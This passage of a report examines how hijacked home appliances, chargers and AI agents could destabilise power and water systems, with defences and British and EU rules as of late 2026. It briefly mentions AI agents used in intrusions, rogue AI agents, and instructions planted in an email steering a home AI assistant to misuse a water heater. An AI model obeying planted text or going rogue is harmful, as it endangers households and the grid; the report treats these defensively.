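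The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital equipment for three months while maintaining critical services. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published detailed steps for isolating vital systems from all other networks. The US has a similar initiative, which is not binding regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The law firm expects that operators who ignore the initiative will find that decision hard to defend after an incident.

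Many operators seem far from ready. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, cites the figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which calls for more spending on security. Manual operation is harder than isolation, because an isolated plant can still run on its own automatic controllers, but it is the only option left when an operator no longer trusts those controllers.

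AI agents shorten the time a utility has to decide whether to isolate its control systems. CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous intrusions that used AI agents, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and in more places, so the established defences still apply. A utility that needs an hour of phone calls to authorise isolation would be too late against an intruder as fast as the quickest model in Booz Allen's laboratory, so it should decide in advance who can disconnect the plant.

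Operators may also have to respond when one of their own AI agents goes rogue. In October, three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### Legal duties

Some separation is mandatory on the North American grid. The critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which NERC writes and US regulators enforce, require owners of important high-voltage equipment to define a network perimeter and to route remote users through an intermediate computer, much like the jump host. Since April 2026, the standards have also required owners of lower-impact sites to be able to detect and disable suppliers' remote access. A requirement to monitor traffic inside the perimeter takes effect in stages from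 October 2028. These standards do not cover water utilities. A 2018 US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their cyber risks but does not require particular barriers.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large energy and water operators to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but many were late.

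The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the law is a system that monitors water pressure. An AI that decided when to stop the chlorine pump would probably be high-risk, but the utility's assistant, which suggests cheaper pumping times from copied data, probably would not. High-risk systems need risk management, automatic records and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027.

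### The power supply

The utility still shares a power grid with homes. If hijacked heaters or a faulty update caused a blackout, the pumps would stop even though nobody had accessed the utility's network and the diode, jump host and separate credentials had all worked.

The utility may also have a commercial link to those homes. Water companies can often delay pumping by an hour, so some let an aggregator shift it to help balance the grid. The aggregator's signal needs its own conduit, and the simple controller must be able to reject the signal when the tank is low.

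In a blackout, how long the utility can supply water depends on how much is in the tank. If the water level is at 4 metres when the power fails, 1,000 cubic metres remain above the 1.5-metre minimum, enough for two hours at average demand. To supply water for longer, the utility needs more storage or a generator with enough fuel.

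## Limits built into devices, control services and the grid

Barriers between computer networks do not remove the electrical link between homes and critical plants. Defences against harm through that link have to limit how much power can change at once or help the grid absorb the change. They can be built into devices, the services that control them, or the way operators run the grid.

### Random delays and gradual changes

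*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require private chargers sold in Great Britain to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their charging rate. The charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second.

In the earlier example, 100,000 chargers of 7 kW all start at the same moment and raise demand by 700 MW. If delays spread those starts evenly over ten minutes, about 167 chargers start each second and demand rises by 70 MW a minute, which power stations can follow far more easily. Every charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over the network. With a 30-minute maximum, demand would rise by about 23 MW a minute. Demand still rises by the full 700 MW, so the delay does little to protect a street transformer that is too small.

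The same delay would make an emergency response too slow. Suppose all 100,000 chargers are running when a large power station fails, and an aggregator tells them to pause. If each waits up to ten minutes, they will have cut demand by only about 12 MW after ten seconds, when the grid may already be close to load shedding. The regulations therefore turn the delay off while a charger is providing fast response to the grid. The exception is sensible, but it removes the protection from the fleets that can change demand fastest, which an intruder in their control service could exploit. The remote adjustment has a similar weakness, because anyone with access to it could shorten the delay.

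Owners can cancel the delay too. BEAMA, a trade association for electrical equipment makers, has asked the government to keep delays to a minimum. A driver who plugs in a car and waits eight minutes for charging to start may well think the charger is broken.

Engineers can also limit how fast each device changes its power. If every charger takes five minutes to climb from zero to 7 kW, demand rises by 140 MW a minute even when all 100,000 start in the same second. Chargers and inverters can come close to this gradual ramp because their electronics adjust power in small steps. An ordinary water heater is either on or off, so a random delay before switching works better.

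### What devices do on their own

The British regulations require that a charger can still charge a car when it loses its network connection. This protects the driver, but the grid also depends on what all the chargers do together. If every idle charger started at full power when it lost its connection, an outage at one company could add hundreds of megawatts of demand. The random delay would at least spread the rise over ten minutes. It would be safer for each charger to keep following its last schedule and get new instructions at a random time after the connection returns.

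Many German generators follow a stronger local rule. According to *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, they must ignore remote commands once grid frequency is more than about 0.2 to 0.5 Hz from normal, depending on the network company's settings. They then raise or lower their output to help bring frequency back toward normal. An intruder's commands to shut them down during a severe power shortage might therefore have no effect. However, the rule only helps after frequency has moved a long way, and a faulty software update could change the settings it relies on.

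Hardware limits how long a surge in demand can last. A 200-litre water heater at 50 °C needs about 7 kWh to reach 80 °C, where a typical mechanical cut-out disconnects the power. A 5 kW heater therefore stops within about an hour and a half, and software cannot override this. The cut-out acts much too late to prevent a sudden fall in frequency, but it stops an attacker from keeping demand high all evening.

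### Caps and approvals in the control service

A company that controls many devices can add limits to its own systems without visiting any homes. Britain's smart meters are a useful model because many have a switch that can disconnect a home's electricity. *Smart metering policy framework post 2025* explains that a communications hub in each home connects its meters to a secure network run by the Data Communications Company (DCC), which Ofgem regulates.

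An energy supplier cannot disconnect a home with a single message. The DCC first translates the supplier's request into a command the meter can read and returns it to the supplier, which checks that it matches the request and adds a digital signature. The meter verifies the signature before it acts. Suppliers also set limits on how many of these commands they expect to send in a given period. If the number exceeds the limit, the DCC holds the commands until the supplier confirms them. An intruder who controlled one supplier's systems would therefore struggle to disconnect a million homes at once.

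Companies that control appliances could use the same design with limits in megawatts. For example, an aggregator might let one account move at most 100 MW in any five minutes unless a second person approves. Someone with a stolen login could then move much less in that time than the 660 MW that pushed the simulated British grid out of its normal frequency range.

The cap has to count each change in power at the time it will happen, not when the command is sent. Suppose a scheduling program tells another 1 MW of chargers every minute for five hours to start at midnight. No single minute's commands look unusual, but demand jumps by 300 MW at midnight.

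Emergency grid services can't wait for a second person to approve them. An aggregator could approve them in advance, up to the amount it has contracted to supply, and require new approval for anything larger. A second approval adds little protection if both approvers use the same compromised login system, or if the second approver is another copy of the AI model that proposed the change.

Companies can also release software in stages. If a manufacturer has 100,000 batteries of 5 kW and updates 1% of them first, a fault that shuts them down removes at most 5 MW of supply instead of 500 MW. But a few days of normal operation in the first group will not reveal a setting that causes trouble only in an emergency, as the German 50.2 Hz rule did. The manufacturer would have to test for that in a laboratory. Staging also leaves most devices exposed for longer when the update fixes a security flaw.

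### German commands that arrive two days late

A valid digital signature does not show that a command is recent. This matters in Germany, where the law requires companies to send some control commands through a certified gateway in the customer's smart-meter system. A local network company might use the gateway to limit electric-car charging when its lines are overloaded.

The German study found that an attacker on the network path could delay an encrypted command without being able to read it. In three laboratory trials with an industry-standard protocol, the equipment accepted every command and carried it out almost 48 hours late. A command meant to relieve the grid on Monday evening could take effect on Wednesday, when it might make matters worse. The gateway ran certified software, but some of the other equipment was still in development, so the trials don't show how every installed system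 would behave.

A large attack would be much harder than delaying one command. In the study's example, a network company limits an 11 kW charger to 4.2 kW, so each delayed command affects 6.8 kW. Matching Europe's main frequency reserve, which rose to 3.45 GW for 2026, would take about 507,000 chargers. Germany probably has more than a million home chargers. However, an attacker would need to intercept enough commands within two days, and the chargers would have to be running when the commands arrived. More than 1,100 companies operate meters in Germany, although some share a software provider.

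The simplest fix is to reject old commands. The protocol in the trials already timestamps each command, but the control box's specification does not require the box to check the timestamp. Checking would take almost no extra computing, although a device with a wrong clock might then reject valid commands. Operators could also renew connections more often, which would increase network traffic. The researchers have not tested any of these fixes in their laboratory. They also warn that control channels outside the smart-meter system, such as those in manufacturers' clouds, may have similar or worse weaknesses.

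### Permissions for home AI assistants

Signatures and expiry times do little to stop an AI assistant from sending a fresh, valid command that nobody in the home wanted. The household can reduce the harm by giving the assistant fewer powers. For example, it could let the assistant choose when the water heater runs and set its temperature between 50 and 60 °C, but not change its safety settings. Instructions planted in an email could then make the assistant waste electricity, but not heat the tank to 75 °C.

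An ordinary program between the AI model and the heater should enforce that range. Planted text may cause the model to ignore its instructions, but it cannot affect a program that only checks whether a number is above 60. The same program could reject commands for devices the home doesn't have, a common source of errors in the HomeBench tests. It would not catch the mistake if someone asked for a warm bedroom but meant the nursery, because both commands would be valid.

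The assistant can request the resident's approval before riskier actions, as Google's now does for device control. The request should state the exact command and come from the device maker's app. If the model writes the request, the wording might be "save energy tonight" when the command would turn off the heating until morning. People tend to approve requests out of habit if they get too many, so the household should require confirmation only for actions such as unlocking a door, turning off a leak sensor or letting the temperature fall below 16 °C.

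Asking users for confirmation also benefits the grid. If 100,000 people receive the same request at once, they will answer at different times, and some will not answer. This spreads out the change much like a random delay. Overnight schedules lose this benefit because few people want to be woken at 00:30 to approve charging.

Limits set in each home cannot prevent devices in many homes from acting at the same time. An assistant can stay within its permissions in each home and still start all the heaters at the same moment. Only a company with data from many homes, such as the assistant's maker or the heaters' manufacturer, can calculate the combined effect and stagger the starts.

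### Keeping room on the power lines

Grid operators regularly calculate the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any power line. If demand then changes suddenly, power stations adjust automatically, and the flow on each line changes before an operator can step in. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes leaving room for this in advance. In simplified form, each line has to meet this condition:

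Scheduled flow + largest sudden increase ≤ line limit

If a line can carry 1,000 MW and a sudden change in demand could add up to 90 MW, the operator schedules no more than 910 MW on it. The calculation is difficult because the 90 MW depends on the schedule. For example, a power station at full output can't produce more, so others have to respond and the power takes different routes.

The researchers developed two methods for finding a safe schedule. One solves the problem in a single step, and the other repeats the calculation to find a cheaper schedule. They tested both on the New England model, allowing demand to rise or fall by up to 8% at every location. The first method raised operating costs by at most 6% and the second by at most 2%.

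Even 2% is expensive for protection against an attack that has never happened. On a grid that spends $5 billion a year on generation, it would cost $100 million a year, though an operator could limit the method to times when the risk seemed high. The method also uses a simplified calculation of power flows that leaves out voltage, so it can't be relied on to prevent the voltage collapses that Shekari and colleagues simulated.

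If lines can tolerate a brief overload, the operator can instead check in advance that adjusting power stations afterwards would clear the overload. This costs less in normal operation. The researchers calculated that the New England model could withstand changes of up to about 9.6% in this way.

### Disconnecting the right customers

The modified relays that Shekari and colleagues tested disconnect demand first where voltage is falling fastest. They do not have to detect an attack, which operators would find hard because a hijacked fleet of devices can look like an ordinary surge in demand. The modified relays disconnected about as much demand as standard ones and also kept the grid model stable after a set of natural faults. The researchers want deeper tests of how the relays handle such faults.

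Disconnecting the wrong customers can make an attack worse. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, simulated attacks that create a harmful feedback loop between parts of a grid. In a 14-junction model, disconnecting the same customers stopped one attack but strengthened another.

Tackett and colleagues trained an AI model to predict which disconnections would help, and it was right in 92% of test cases. They made it cautious, so it missed about a third of the disconnections that would have worked. When it recommended one, it was wrong about 5% of the time. It needed ten seconds of data, whereas the relays in the 2019 simulations by Huang and colleagues began disconnecting customers after two and a half seconds. The model therefore seems better suited to disturbances that grow slowly than to a sudden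 surge from home devices. Everyone on Tackett's team is affiliated with the company whose simulator produced the data, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real grid.

Scheduling with spare margin and targeted load shedding have also only been simulated, but Britain's grid already uses fast battery reserves. However, if a manufacturer can remotely turn off its batteries' automatic response to frequency, an intruder in its cloud could remove the reserve just before causing a disturbance. Batteries also run down, so power stations or other reserves have to take over.

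### Rules in late 2026

British and European rules cover some of these defences, but many of them have yet to take effect.

| Rule | Main coverage | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British charge-point regulations | Private car chargers | In force |
| British smart-appliance regulations | Chargers, electric heating and home batteries | Due to apply from 31 December 2027 |
| British load-control licence | Companies that control home appliances for the grid | Applications planned from March 2027; required from March 2028 |
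| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, including appliance controllers of 300 MW or more | Still before Parliament in late November |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products sold in the EU | Reporting duties since September 2026; main duties from December 2027 |
| Lithuanian limits on remote access | Solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW | In force |

The appliance regulations would replace the charge-point rules. A consultation opened in December 2025 under the *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* proposed minimum requirements for cybersecurity and grid stability. The draft would extend random delays to the other appliances it covers, including electric heating.

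The new licence applies to the companies that send the commands. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), the government's August response on licensing, sets out a "load control check". Before sending a command, a company would have to consider the command's effects on appliances and the grid, use trusted data and look for irregularities. Six of the 25 organisations that answered the question about the draft opposed it, mostly because they thought its wording was too broad. The government replied that companies need only take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. It has not set a limit in megawatts and is still asking companies what checks they already use.

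Companies below the UK government's proposed 300 MW threshold would face lighter security requirements and have 18 months to show that they comply. For companies licensed when the rules take effect, the deadline would be September 2029. The Bill covering larger controllers was close to completion in late November, when the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

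According to Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), the regulator can revoke a company's licence to control home appliances, as a last resort, if the company breaks the security regulations. But if Ofgem takes more than nine months to process an application, the company gets its licence automatically. This protects businesses from slow paperwork, but it could also let a company control appliances before Ofgem has finished checking it.

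The EU Cyber Resilience Act deals mainly with the security of individual products. Manufacturers must design products securely, fix weaknesses and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. This should make devices harder to hijack, but large numbers of secure chargers can still start at the same time.

Restrictions on manufacturers' remote access address the concentration of control more directly. Lithuania bars manufacturers from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW. The rule doesn't cover a typical 5 kW rooftop system, even though a manufacturer may be able to control thousands of them remotely. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that British ministers were considering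 a power to ban essential services from buying from risky suppliers. This might keep some equipment out of power stations without affecting what households buy.

### When every device complies but the fleet is dangerous

Suppose four British companies each control 290 MW of chargers and heaters. Each is below the 300 MW threshold, their devices are secure, and their customers have agreed to the service. If all four follow the same signal and can switch everything on within seconds, they add 1,160 MW of demand, more than the 1,027 MW that triggered load shedding in a simulation of the British grid without batteries.

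No single company caused the problem or could have seen it from its own records. Britain's target of 10–12 GW of flexible household and small-business demand by 2030 makes this kind of overlap more likely. The government told companies it would not hold them responsible for matters beyond their reasonable control, which is fair to each company but leaves nobody responsible for their combined effect.

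AI assistants make it less clear who is responsible. The law firm CMS explained in its summary of the original proposal that deciding how an appliance runs would count as load control, even if a separate home energy manager carried out the decision. The proposal could therefore cover the maker of an AI assistant. But the government has since proposed to exempt companies that control appliances for the customer's benefit and do not sell services to grid operators or electricity traders. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero invited comments on the exemptions until 7 September. A company whose assistant moves charging to the cheapest hour for millions of households might qualify for an exemption, although the assistant's effect on the grid could be the same as an aggregator's.

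Whoever can see a problem and change its cause should probably be responsible for it. A company should answer for a faulty command to its own fleet, and an electricity supplier for a tariff that makes all its customers' chargers start at once. A dangerous setting required by regulation is different, because the manufacturer had to use it. Germany's network companies retrofitted solar systems that had the mandatory 50.2 Hz setting, and electricity customers paid for most of the work through their bills.

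Only the grid operator is well placed to add up the plans of several companies. It could require them to report large scheduled changes in advance, and tell them to stagger the starts when the total is too high. Britain's planned licence offers a way to do this by requiring load controllers to join the Grid Code, the technical rules for using the national transmission network. The government has left the specific requirements to the bodies that maintain the code, and in August it was still working out what changes the code would need.
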